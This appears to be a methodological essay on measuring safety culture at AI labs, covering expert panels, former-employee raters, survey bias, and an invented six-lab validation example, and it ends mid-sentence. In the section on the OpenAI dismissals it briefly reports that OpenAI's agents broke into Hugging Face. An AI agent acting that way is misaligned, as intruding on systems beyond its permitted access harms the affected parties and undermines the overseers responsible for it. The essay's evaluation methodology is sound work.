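Granger Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate and energy for decades, gives general cautions in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). Some subjects have specialists but nobody who knows enough to predict well, and a formal procedure can't create that knowledge. Experts should give numbers because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Combining their answers can also hide a disagreement about how the world works. If half a panel sees resignations as a sign of bad culture and half doesn't, the average represents neither view. The evaluator should publish each expert's answers under a codename, alongside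 the combined result.

### When experts only know the reputation

An outside expert who has never seen how a lab works, if asked what percentage of its staff would feel safe raising concerns, will probably base the estimate on the lab's reputation. The procedure can make that estimate look scientific without adding any information about the lab.

Adding more experts barely helps. If each expert's estimate is typically off by σ points, and the errors of any two experts correlate at ρ, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is

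σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If σ is 15 points and ρ is 0.6 because the experts have all read the same stories, the average of ten experts would be off by about 12 points. Even a thousand experts would only reduce this to 11.6, whereas ten experts with independent errors would reduce it to 4.7.

Seed questions can reveal this problem, though they don't solve it either. A well-calibrated expert who knows little about a lab should give a very wide range. If the best-calibrated experts estimate that anywhere from 20 to 90 percent of a lab's staff would agree with the statement, the evaluator has learned that outsiders can't judge that lab. The report should give that range instead of its midpoint, 55 percent.

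The evaluator could test directly whether the experts' answers reflect the labs' reputations by putting the same questions to a second group who follow AI news but have no special expertise. If both groups rank the labs in the same order and give similar percentages, the experts' answers probably add little information beyond the labs' public image.

A better design gives experts evidence that the public doesn't have. Auditors or researchers with access to a lab could draw safety concerns at random from its internal records and write a short case file on each, with all names removed. The file would describe what an engineer reported, who responded and how quickly, whether the release date changed, and what happened to the engineer over the following year. Experts would then estimate, for example, how many of 100 engineers who had watched the case would raise a similar concern.

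Four files from each of nine labs would make 36 files. If 12 experts each read nine files, one from every lab, every file would get three independent judgements. The same mix of strict and lenient experts would also judge every lab. The evaluator could include a few invented files to check that experts notice an obviously bad response.

Random selection is essential, because a lab that picked its own cases would pick flattering ones. Even a random sample includes only concerns that someone dared to write down, so a lab where people keep quiet might produce a few minor cases that managers handled well. The evaluator should tell experts how many concerns the lab recorded per 100 engineers and ask them to allow for unreported ones. Former employees might know about some of the unreported concerns.

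The evaluator can also measure how much a lab's name affects the ratings by giving some experts the files with the names left in. If files from a well-regarded lab score 10 points higher when experts see the lab's name, and files from a distrusted lab score 10 points lower, reputation has widened the gap between the labs by 20 points.

All of this depends on labs granting access. If a lab refuses, the evaluator can still write anonymised case files from court records and press reports. But experts may recognise the cases, and the files will contain only information that the people who produced the published ratings could also have used. The evaluator should report estimates based on these files separately from those based on internal records.

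## Using former employees as raters

Former employees can use their own experience, rather than a lab's reputation, to rate how it treats safety concerns. An engineer who recently left may remember who asked to delay a launch, who refused, and what happened to the person who asked. The engineer may also know whether the team finished testing a model before release or cut the tests short to meet a deadline, which outsiders can't learn from reading the lab's testing policy.

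Former employees who rate a lab are what organisational researchers call key informants. *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants* (Kumar, Stern and Anderson, 1993) says that key informants should know about the subject and be able and willing to talk about it. At AI labs these criteria often conflict, because the people who saw the most important decisions usually have the most confidential information to protect.

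### What former staff have said

The best-known statement is the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

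The letter is weak evidence about either company's culture. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details, and an evaluator can't score a general accusation. The signatories' explanation, reproduced in Quartz, was that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". So the lack of detail could mean that they had no striking episodes to report, or that they couldn't describe the ones they had.

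OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Former staff could say whether employees trusted it. AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former insiders at frontier labs, many of whom didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. An evaluator would need separate answers for each lab.

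Later accounts were more specific. In an interview published by Fortune (2024) in August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, when he left that October, complained of increasingly tight limits on his published research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, later told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Windows Central adds that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, rejected this in an internal memo.

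Cunningham's account is probably the most useful of these, because he came from outside the safety teams and wrote to people who could have contradicted him. Three similar complaints about publishing are better evidence than 13 signatures on a general statement, but they cover only one part of a lab's culture.

Former staff of other labs have also spoken. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI very publicly within a week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research. 10News reports that Sharma wrote in his letter about how difficult it had become to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions. That is close to a definition of weak safety culture, but an evaluator would want to know which actions he meant.

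Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The speaker of New York City's council then asked him to testify at a hearing alongside representatives of large AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon's complaint is mostly about the race between labs. A lab could race recklessly and still have managers who listen to objections, so his warning should count for little in a score for reporting culture.

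The reaction to his post may be more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. Employees who do that under their own names presumably don't expect to lose their jobs, which counts in Anthropic's favour unless they later suffered for it.

Legal documents are more careful than social media posts, but they mostly deal with subjects other than safety culture. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that former staff also wrote to California's attorney general to oppose OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Both documents are about who should control OpenAI rather than what happens to an engineer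 who objects to a launch.

### Who leaves, and who talks

People who leave a lab differ from those who stay, and those who also speak publicly differ even more. Suppose a lab starts the year with 1,000 staff, of whom 200 feel unable to raise safety concerns. Over the year, 30 percent of those 200 leave, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Of the leavers who felt unable to raise concerns, 25 percent publicly share their views of the lab, compared with 2.5 percent of the other leavers.

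| Group | Felt able to speak up | Felt unable to | Share who felt unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| People who stayed | 720 | 140 | 16% |
| People who left | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| People who left and spoke publicly | 2 | 15 | 88% |

Someone who judged this lab by the public statements of former staff would think nearly everyone there was afraid. A survey of current staff would be much closer to the truth but slightly too favourable, because some of the unhappiest people have left. An evaluator with a random sample of each group can weight each group's result by its share of the total. Here 14 percent of the staff left, so the estimate is 0.14 × 43 + 0.86 × 16 ≈ 20 percent, which is correct.

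Real leavers and stayers may differ less than this on some questions. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at top AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. So worry about the technology isn't confined to people who quit. But leavers and stayers seem most likely to differ on how their own managers react to bad news, which these employees were not describing.

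Favourable accounts are rarer, partly because satisfied employees who leave for better jobs have no reason to write essays. But Brundage thinks people overestimate the downsides of speaking up at OpenAI, and the three researchers the company dismissed in October 2026 praised its earlier culture.

### What exit interviews and employer reviews can add

Many companies ask employees why they are leaving, but the answers depend on when the question is asked. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons people gave as they left with the reasons they gave 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38 percent to 12 percent, while the share who blamed their supervisor rose from 4 percent to 24 percent. People who are leaving may need a reference, which makes "a better offer" a safe reason to give. A lab's own exit interviews could therefore make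 its managers look better than its former staff think they are.

Waiting longer to interview former employees also has a drawback, because their memories may become less reliable. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past—Or Is It?*, asked chief executives what strategy their organisation had followed two years earlier, and 58 percent of the answers disagreed with what they had reported at the time. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) replied in *Retrospective Reports in Organizational Research* that much of the problem lay in how Golden measured strategy, and that better questions get reliable answers. An evaluator could reasonably interview people between six months and two years after they leave, and ask about events, such as whether anyone delayed the launch, instead of impressions, such as whether management was committed to safety. Memories of events should stay accurate for longer.

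Employer review sites such as Glassdoor offer far more accounts than an evaluator could collect, and outside records give some support for using them to measure culture. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2022) found that the text of employees' reviews helped to predict corporate misconduct, even after allowing for a company's past violations. *Toxic Culture Is Driving the Great Resignation* (Sull, Sull and Zweig, 2022) found that a toxic culture, as described in reviews, predicted a company's staff turnover 10.4 times as well as pay did. Unlike the misconduct finding, the turnover finding is partly circular, because unhappy people both write bad reviews and leave.

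People choose whether to post reviews, however, and those with extreme opinions are more likely to do so. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2021) found that reviews became less polarised when Glassdoor required people to write one in return for reading others. A review of a lab may also cover only things like hours and food, which tell an evaluator nothing about dangerous capabilities. Review scores are therefore more useful as a discriminant check. If a safety culture survey matches a lab's Glassdoor rating more closely than it matches former employees' accounts of safety concerns, it may be measuring whether people liked working there.

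### Old teams and new jobs

A former employee knows one part of a lab at one time, and that part may no longer exist. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team when Jan Leike left in May 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as Superalignment's apparent successor. Former members of either team can describe how OpenAI treated the team, which is relevant to the company's record but not necessarily to its current culture.

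Former staff can also be unsure why their colleagues left. Kokotajlo suspected that others who resigned shared his belief that OpenAI wasn't ready for the AI it was close to building, but he couldn't speak for all of them. An evaluator who asks former staff about the whole company will get a mixture of experience and rumour. Asking only about meetings they attended and decisions they worked on avoids most of the rumour.

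Former employees' new jobs can also bias their ratings. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved to Thinking Machines Lab by February 2025. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. Both companies compete with OpenAI. Brundage left hoping to found or join a nonprofit, and now argues for independent audits of labs. None of this makes their accounts false, but bad publicity for OpenAI could benefit raters who own shares in a rival and hurt those who still own OpenAI shares, so the evaluator needs to record both kinds of shareholding.

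### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The hardest case so far for an evaluator dates from October 2026, when OpenAI had just dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

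Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they say they acted within the company's norms and deny being the source of a leak to the press. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

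| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety groups. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email | All three broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | The investigation file |
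| Were the rules clear? | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing as they worked | The policies were clear | Dated copies of the policies, and what colleagues on the same work did |
| Did OpenAI explain its decision? | Korbak says he got one reason, orally, with no details | It has given no specific reasons in public | Dismissal letters and notes of the meetings |
| How did it affect colleagues? | They are now afraid to speak | The company agrees with the letter's recommendations and still wants outside evaluators | An anonymous survey of current staff |

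Both sides have reasons to present events favourably. The researchers want to protect their reputations, and OpenAI wants to keep its staff and avoid a lawsuit. Some details fit either account. Wang says that an executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that IT failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes of doing so. If that is right, dismissal seems harsh, but OpenAI may know of other violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics. OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold them, but an evaluator shouldn't give it credit for evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

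The evaluator can measure the effect on colleagues without knowing who is right. Staff could become afraid to call an outside evaluator even if all three dismissals were fair, because they don't know which rule the researchers broke. Asking current staff "Do you know what you may tell an outside evaluator?" would test this directly.

A fair score for the dismissals themselves is a range. An evaluator who has collected plenty of ordinary episodes can leave even a famous dispute unresolved, because it hardly changes the lab's overall score. Suppose the evaluator scores episodes from 0 to 4, and this one would get 1 on the researchers' account and 3 on OpenAI's. If eleven other episodes at the lab average 2.5, the overall score is between 2.4 and 2.5. If there are only two others, with the same average, it is between 2.0 and 2.7.

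The letter is also one of the most favourable accounts of OpenAI that former staff have published. The three write that until they were dismissed, they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly." This is more credible because people with a grievance usually have no reason to praise their former employer. But the praise also helps their case, since it implies that they behaved normally and the company changed.

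OpenAI had disputed dismissals before this one. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, it also dismissed Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Ryan Beiermeister, the executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, denies the company's allegation of discrimination, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Large companies dismiss people regularly, and some of those people will have raised concerns, so a list like this can look like a pattern even if raising concerns didn't lead to the dismissals. Personnel records could show whether staff who had raised concerns lost their jobs more often than similar staff who hadn't.

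### Choosing whom to interview

The evaluator should seek out former staff instead of waiting for volunteers, ideally from a complete list of people who have left the lab. If there is no such list, professional networking sites show many people's job titles and dates. The evaluator could sort people by type of team (safety, model training, product, and policy or operations) and by which of three periods they left in, then invite people at random from each of the 12 groups. Five interviews per group would make 60 per lab. Smaller labs won't have enough former staff for this, so their results should be reported with wider uncertainty ranges.

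Inviting former employees at random brings in people who left for ordinary reasons, such as higher pay, a return to university or a move to another city. Including them is the main protection against the 88 percent in the table above. The evaluator should wait until the end to ask raters why they left, because someone who has just explained a bitter resignation may remember everything before it more negatively.

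People who have worked at two labs are especially valuable as raters. If Coxon, for example, rated both Anthropic and OpenAI on the same scale, his strictness would affect both scores equally and so wouldn't change the difference between them. A few dozen such people could make the ratings of several labs comparable, though each would be comparing different teams in different years.

### Asking about episodes

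The interviewer should ask about the most recent relevant episode, not the most memorable one, which will usually be the worst. Three questions cover most of what former staff know:

- Think of the last major release you worked on. Who could have delayed it, and did anyone try?
- Think of the last time someone on your team raised a safety concern. Who answered, and how long did it take?
- Here are the steps that the company's safety framework required at the time. Which of them did you see happen?

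The evaluator then needs a written description for each point on the scale, because one person's "poor" is another's "normal for a start-up". For the question about concerns, it might look like this:

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person who raised the concern lost work, pay or standing because of it |
| 1 | Nobody with the power to act replied |
| 2 | Someone with the power to act replied, but gave no reasons |
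| 3 | Someone with the power to act replied with reasons within a month |
| 4 | As for 3, and someone outside the team also checked the decision |

A manager can reject a concern and still earn a 4, because the scale measures how the lab handled the concern, and some concerns are mistaken. Two people who haven't discussed the interview should score each transcript after the lab's name has been removed from it.

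Researchers commonly check agreement within a team by comparing the spread of its members' scores with the spread that random answers would produce. If *s*² is the variance of the scores and the scale has *A* points, the agreement is

r = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1) / 12).

On this five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. Four former teammates who score 2, 2, 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.25, so agreement is 0.88, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. If they score 0, 1, 3 and 4, the variance is 3.3 and agreement is negative, which researchers treat as no agreement. In that case, the evaluator should find out whether the four worked under different managers.

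High agreement among former employees can also mislead. Teammates who left together may have spent months discussing what went wrong, and people who signed the same letter have already agreed on a version of events. The evaluator should record these links and count a closely connected group as little more than one informant.

Current staff should answer the same questions as former employees, ideally staff who worked on the same teams at the same time. If both groups say that a safety objection delayed a 2025 release, leaving probably hasn't distorted the memory. If only the former employees remember an objection, either resentment has distorted their account or their former colleagues are afraid to mention it. Dated internal messages could show which explanation is right.

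### What people are free to say

A respondent who has signed a non-disparagement agreement can praise a lab but not criticise it, which pushes scores up. Suppose five former employees would give a lab scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the two who would score it lowest decline to answer, the average rises from 2 to 3. OpenAI released most former staff from such terms after the 2024 dispute, but not everyone, and other labs have used them too. The evaluator should ask each person at the start whether any agreement limits their answers, and record "can't say" separately from "don't know". The average should exclude anyone who isn't free to criticise the lab.

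Fear can have the same effect without a contract. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed silent in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up seemed professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity. The 82 percent figure is weak evidence about frontier labs, because "AI workers" can mean almost anyone in the industry and a marketing firm profits from a striking number. But both fears would apply equally to a former employee who still owns shares and hopes to work at another lab.

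Whistleblower laws are of limited help to an evaluator. LawAI explains that California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency or inside their company, and bans company policies that prevent such reports. SB 53 adds protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people inside the company. Neither law covers interviews with a private evaluator. Much of what an evaluator wants to know would fall outside these laws even if someone told a regulator, because it isn't illegal for a manager to, for example, ignore an engineer's email.

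The interviewer should ask how people behaved and avoid technical details. Answering "How long did your manager take to reply?" reveals no trade secrets, but answering "What could the unreleased model do?" may break a confidentiality agreement and isn't needed for the score. Respondents should not send documents. The evaluator should pay for independent legal advice for any respondent who wants it, and ask each lab to promise in writing not to take action against respondents for their answers about culture. If a lab refuses, the evaluator should report that.

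Labs may also object to the evaluator. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. A university partner can help. Coventry University worked with AIWI on its survey of lab staff, and the university's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions.

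A description such as "a member of a four-person team who left in March" may identify someone without naming them, so the evaluator should publish no result based on fewer than five people and paraphrase distinctive stories. OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it, and a court could order an evaluator to hand over interview notes. The evaluator can limit what anyone could obtain by setting a schedule, before the study begins, for deleting names soon after each interview.

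### When the rater's departure is already in the score

If an instrument counts departures over safety, some former employees have already affected its score by leaving. People who judge labs informally also take departures into account. In 2024, Lawfare cited the resignations of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to argue that the earlier dispute between OpenAI's board and Sam Altman was about more than corporate politics. If an evaluator asked Leike to rate OpenAI and compared his rating with the score from an instrument that counts his resignation, Leike would have influenced both the rating and the score.

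As with press reports of resignations, the evaluator can leave the departures item out of the comparison. With former employees there is also another option, which is to keep the item and exclude the raters whose exits it counts. Suppose 40 former employees give a lab an average of 2.1, and six of them, whose departures made the news, average 0.8. The other 34 then average

(40 × 2.1 − 6 × 0.8) / 34 ≈ 2.3.

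The exclusion should apply to every lab in the comparison, or only the labs with the most publicised resignations would gain from it. The exclusion also removes some of the best-informed people. The evaluator can still use their accounts of other people's concerns to decide what to look for in a lab's records. There is some reason to expect the records to mention such concerns, because in most of the AI and technology whistleblower cases AIWI has collected, the person raised the concern internally first.

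## Running the comparison and reporting what it shows

The evaluator should publish a dated plan for the comparison before the expert panel answers its first question. The correlations mean less if the evaluator decides which items and experts to include after seeing the results, because by then they can nearly always find a reason to drop an awkward item or a hostile expert.

This example applies the five-item instrument from the discussion of shared evidence to six labs, P to U. Four of the items, including departures over safety and the published whistleblowing policy, come from public sources, and the fifth is a staff survey. The labs and figures are invented.

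### Decisions to fix beforehand

| Decision | Plan for the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which items count | All five, equally weighted, with a separate test of the survey alone | Keeping whichever version agrees best |
| What to cut from the public rating | Everything that shares a fact or an event with the instrument, as marked by two people who haven't seen any scores | Cutting only the items that reduce agreement |
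| Missing data | An undisclosed item gets 50 out of 100, and the evaluator repeats the analysis with 0 and with 100 | Treating silence as good or bad practice |
| How to combine the panel | Equal weights, with performance weights as the alternative | Choosing the weights afterwards |
| Who is blinded | The panel, the people who score the instrument, and the analyst | Letting one score influence another |
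| What counts against the instrument | A correlation with the panel that is below 0.7, or no higher than the correlation with openness | Explaining away a bad result |

If an instrument gives points for a lab's written promises about culture, the cleaned rating should leave out the "strong risk culture" item in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The panel and the people who score the instrument shouldn't see each other's results. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions. The analyst can also work with codes instead of lab names until the calculations are finished.

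The 0.7 threshold comes from the formula for noise given earlier. If the instrument and the panel each have a reliability of 0.8, and would correlate at 0.9 without noise, the evaluator should expect an observed correlation of about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The evaluator should expect much less agreement with a broad public rating. Smith, Yount and Sorra (2017), in *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores*, compared 140,316 staff survey responses from 164 American hospitals with safety scores from the nonprofit Consumer Reports. They found that, after adjusting for hospital size, ownership and teaching status, a hospital whose survey score was one standard deviation higher had a safety score only 0.24 standard deviations higher. The link came mostly from one of the safety score's five parts, patients' reports of how well staff explained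 medicines and discharge. None of the survey measures was related to mortality.

Smith and colleagues conclude that both measures are mostly valid and complement each other. That seems generous for such a weak link, but the pattern makes sense because patients had watched the staff at work and knew things that a table of outcomes doesn't show. This is also a reason to give the most weight to a panel with inside knowledge.

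### What a published plan can't prevent

Researchers don't always follow their plans. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 300 psychology publications with their preregistered plans and found inconsistencies in important elements such as the statistical model. It also matched 193 of the preregistered studies with 193 that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but the paper found no sign that preregistration had prevented researchers from choosing analyses that gave the results they wanted.

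Even a plan that researchers follow exactly can be biased. Maziarz warns of "pre-hacking", in which researchers choose a favourable analysis before registering it. The risk is greater with public ratings, because they already exist when the evaluator designs the instrument. Someone could try twenty sets of weights, keep the set that best matches the AI Safety Index, and register it as the plan. Nobody can do this with a panel that hasn't answered yet, which is another reason to make the panel the main test. The evaluator could also ask a sceptic, such as someone from a lab that expects to score badly, to criticise the plan before it is final.

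### The six labs

The public rating runs from 0 to 4.3, like the Index. The cleaned rating uses the same scale but counts only evidence that the instrument doesn't also use. The panel has twelve members with inside knowledge, some former employees and some auditors with access to internal records. It excludes anyone whose departure the instrument counts. Each member estimated what percentage of a lab's staff would agree with "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and the table gives the median of the combined answers. Openness is the percentage of 100 facts about its models and business that each lab publishes.

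| Lab | Culture instrument | Public rating | Cleaned rating | Panel median | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 72% | 68% |
| Q | 72 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 58% | 55% |
| R | 63 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 78% | 47% |
| S | 59 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 51% | 61% |
| T | 46 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 66% | 30% |
| U | 33 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 38% | 22% |

The instrument ranks the labs in the order P, Q, R, S, T, U. The panel puts them second, fourth, first, fifth, third and sixth. The squared differences are 1, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 0, which add up to 14, so

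ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 0.60.

The other comparisons work the same way.

| Instrument compared with | Sum of squared differences | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Public rating | 2 | 0.94 |
| Cleaned rating | 16 | 0.54 |
| Panel | 14 | 0.60 |
| Openness | 6 | 0.83 |

Only the first of these reaches the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six labs.

An evaluator who had calculated only that first correlation would have announced a success. By the plan's rule, the instrument fails twice, because 0.60 is below both 0.7 and 0.83. Six labs make 15 pairs, and the instrument and the panel rank four of them differently: P and R, Q and R, Q and T, and S and T. In all four, the instrument gives the higher score to the lab that publishes more, which may explain why it fails.

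The drop from 0.94 to 0.54 could have two causes. Cleaning may have removed contamination, or it may have removed so much good evidence that the rating no longer covers culture properly, which SIOP calls criterion deficiency. The panel of insiders can help to distinguish the two. Its scores correlate at only 0.37 with the public rating but at 0.60 with the cleaned rating. If cleaning had mainly removed good evidence, the correlation should have fallen.

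### Other reasonable analyses

Another competent analyst might have made different choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts independently reanalysed data from 100 published studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses found nearly the same effect size as the original, and 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert came no closer to the original results.

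Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose that researchers list all the analyses they could justify and show the results together. For the six labs, there are two obvious choices to vary. The first is the score for Lab R's whistleblowing policy. The lab doesn't publish it, so the plan scored that item 50 but allowed for any score from 0 to 100. The second is whether to weight the panel's answers equally or by performance. Performance weights put Lab P ahead of Lab R.

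| Score for Lab R's missing item | Panel, equal weights | Panel, performance weights | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 50 (main analysis) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The instrument passes in only one of the six versions, the one that uses performance weights and assumes Lab R has a perfect policy. That version is possible, so the evaluator should report it, but not as the headline result.

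The list should leave out comparisons that answer a different question. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, from a statistics textbook, makes this point about analyses in general. Agreement with the public rating and agreement with the cleaned rating measure different things, so averaging 0.94 and 0.54 would be meaningless.

The plan lists a separate test of the staff survey alone because that is also a different question. The survey scores for labs P to U are 65, 60, 75, 55, 70 and 45. They correlate with the panel at 0.94, with the cleaned rating at 0.66, with the public rating at 0.14 and with openness at 0.09. The survey seems to contain good information about culture, which the four public items obscure.

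If the evaluator had thought of testing the survey alone only after the full instrument failed, the 0.94 would be much weaker evidence. Five items can be combined in 31 ways, and one of those combinations might match the panel well by luck. In that case, the evaluator should describe the survey as a promising idea and test it on new judgements.

### What different patterns mean

| Public rating | Cleaned rating | Panel | Openness | Likely meaning | Next step |
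|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | High | Shared evidence or disclosure explains the agreement | Drop the public items and test what remains |
| High | High | Low | Low | Both may reflect written policies that insiders don't see in practice | Ask staff whether they have seen the policies used |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The instrument may detect things that outsiders can't see | Check whether the panel and the survey share a grievance |
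| High | High | High | Low | The best case for the instrument | Repeat with a new panel, and test whether it tracks change |
| High | High | High | High | Better labs may also be more open, or openness may influence every score | Compare labs that disclose similar amounts |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The instrument is poor, the judges disagree, or culture varies within labs | Check the panel's agreement, then compare teams |

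Evaluators are most likely to be flattered when the survey agrees with insiders but not with the public rating, because they would like to have found something everyone else missed. But former employees on the panel may have worked with the people who answered the survey and may share their view of one bad manager. Evaluators can test this by recalculating the panel's median without anyone from the teams that supplied most of the survey answers.

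As the earlier arithmetic showed, reputation can still produce agreement in any of these rows. Openness is only one rival explanation, and the full matrix of qualities and methods can be used to test several at once.

### Tests on change over time

Two measures can agree about which labs are better because both reflect something that rarely changes, such as a lab's size or country. A lab's country can't explain why its score fell between March and September, so checking whether an instrument and a rating also agree about changes over time is a harder test.

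The main remaining problem is news, because reports of a single resignation can lower both a lab's safety culture score and its outside rating. The evaluator therefore needs to know which score changed first and what the public knew at the time.

| Date | Lab V | Lab W |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Survey 70, rating 2.4 | Survey 70, rating 2.4 |
| May 2027 | No public news | A well-known researcher resigns in protest |
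| September 2027 | Survey 58 | Survey 58 |
| December 2027 | Rating 2.4 | Rating 1.9 |
| February 2028 | Reporters reveal that managers ignored warnings the previous summer | No public news |
| June 2028 | Rating 1.9 | Rating 1.9 |

At both labs, survey scores fell before the outside ratings did. At Lab W this order means little, because staff and raters could both have been reacting to the resignation, and raters publish less often. At Lab V, survey scores fell five months before the public learned that anything was wrong, which is the kind of warning a measure of safety culture is supposed to give.

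One such case could be luck, so the evaluator should also count false alarms, meaning drops in survey scores that no later evidence explains. A dated log of public events makes this possible. Before looking at each new set of survey scores, the evaluator marks the labs that have had major news since the previous set and analyses them separately. If ratings usually fall before survey scores do, staff may be reacting to the ratings.

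Changes are also harder to measure than levels. If two rounds of a survey have the same reliability and the same spread of scores, the reliability of the change between them is

(reliability of each round − correlation between rounds) / (1 − correlation between rounds).

If the measure has a reliability of 0.8 and its scores correlate at 0.7 between rounds, the reliability of the change scores is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If the changes in the rating were equally noisy, even perfect agreement about the real changes would produce a correlation of only about 0.33. A weak correlation between changes would therefore be little reason to reject the instrument.

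Grades can also move when reviewers or questions change, as the reshuffling of the Index's lower ranks probably shows. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the same graders the evidence from both periods at once, in random order and with the dates removed.

Few studies in other fields have the right timing. In the hospital comparison, some of the outcome data were up to two years older than the survey, and some of the mortality data were up to four years older. *Association between hospital accreditation and healthcare providers' perceptions of patient safety culture* has a better design. It used staff surveys from 71 private Brazilian hospitals between 2014 and 2022, long enough to follow an outside judgement and a culture score together. A comparison of AI labs could begin with two surveys a year and one panel that is asked only about events since the last survey.

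### A model reporting paragraph

The report should show what the evaluator planned, what changed and what failed. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, contrast "The methods were preregistered online" with a sentence that gives the place and date of preregistration and commits the researchers to noting any departures. They also recommend stating exactly how much data the researchers excluded and under which rule.

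For the six labs, the paragraph might read:

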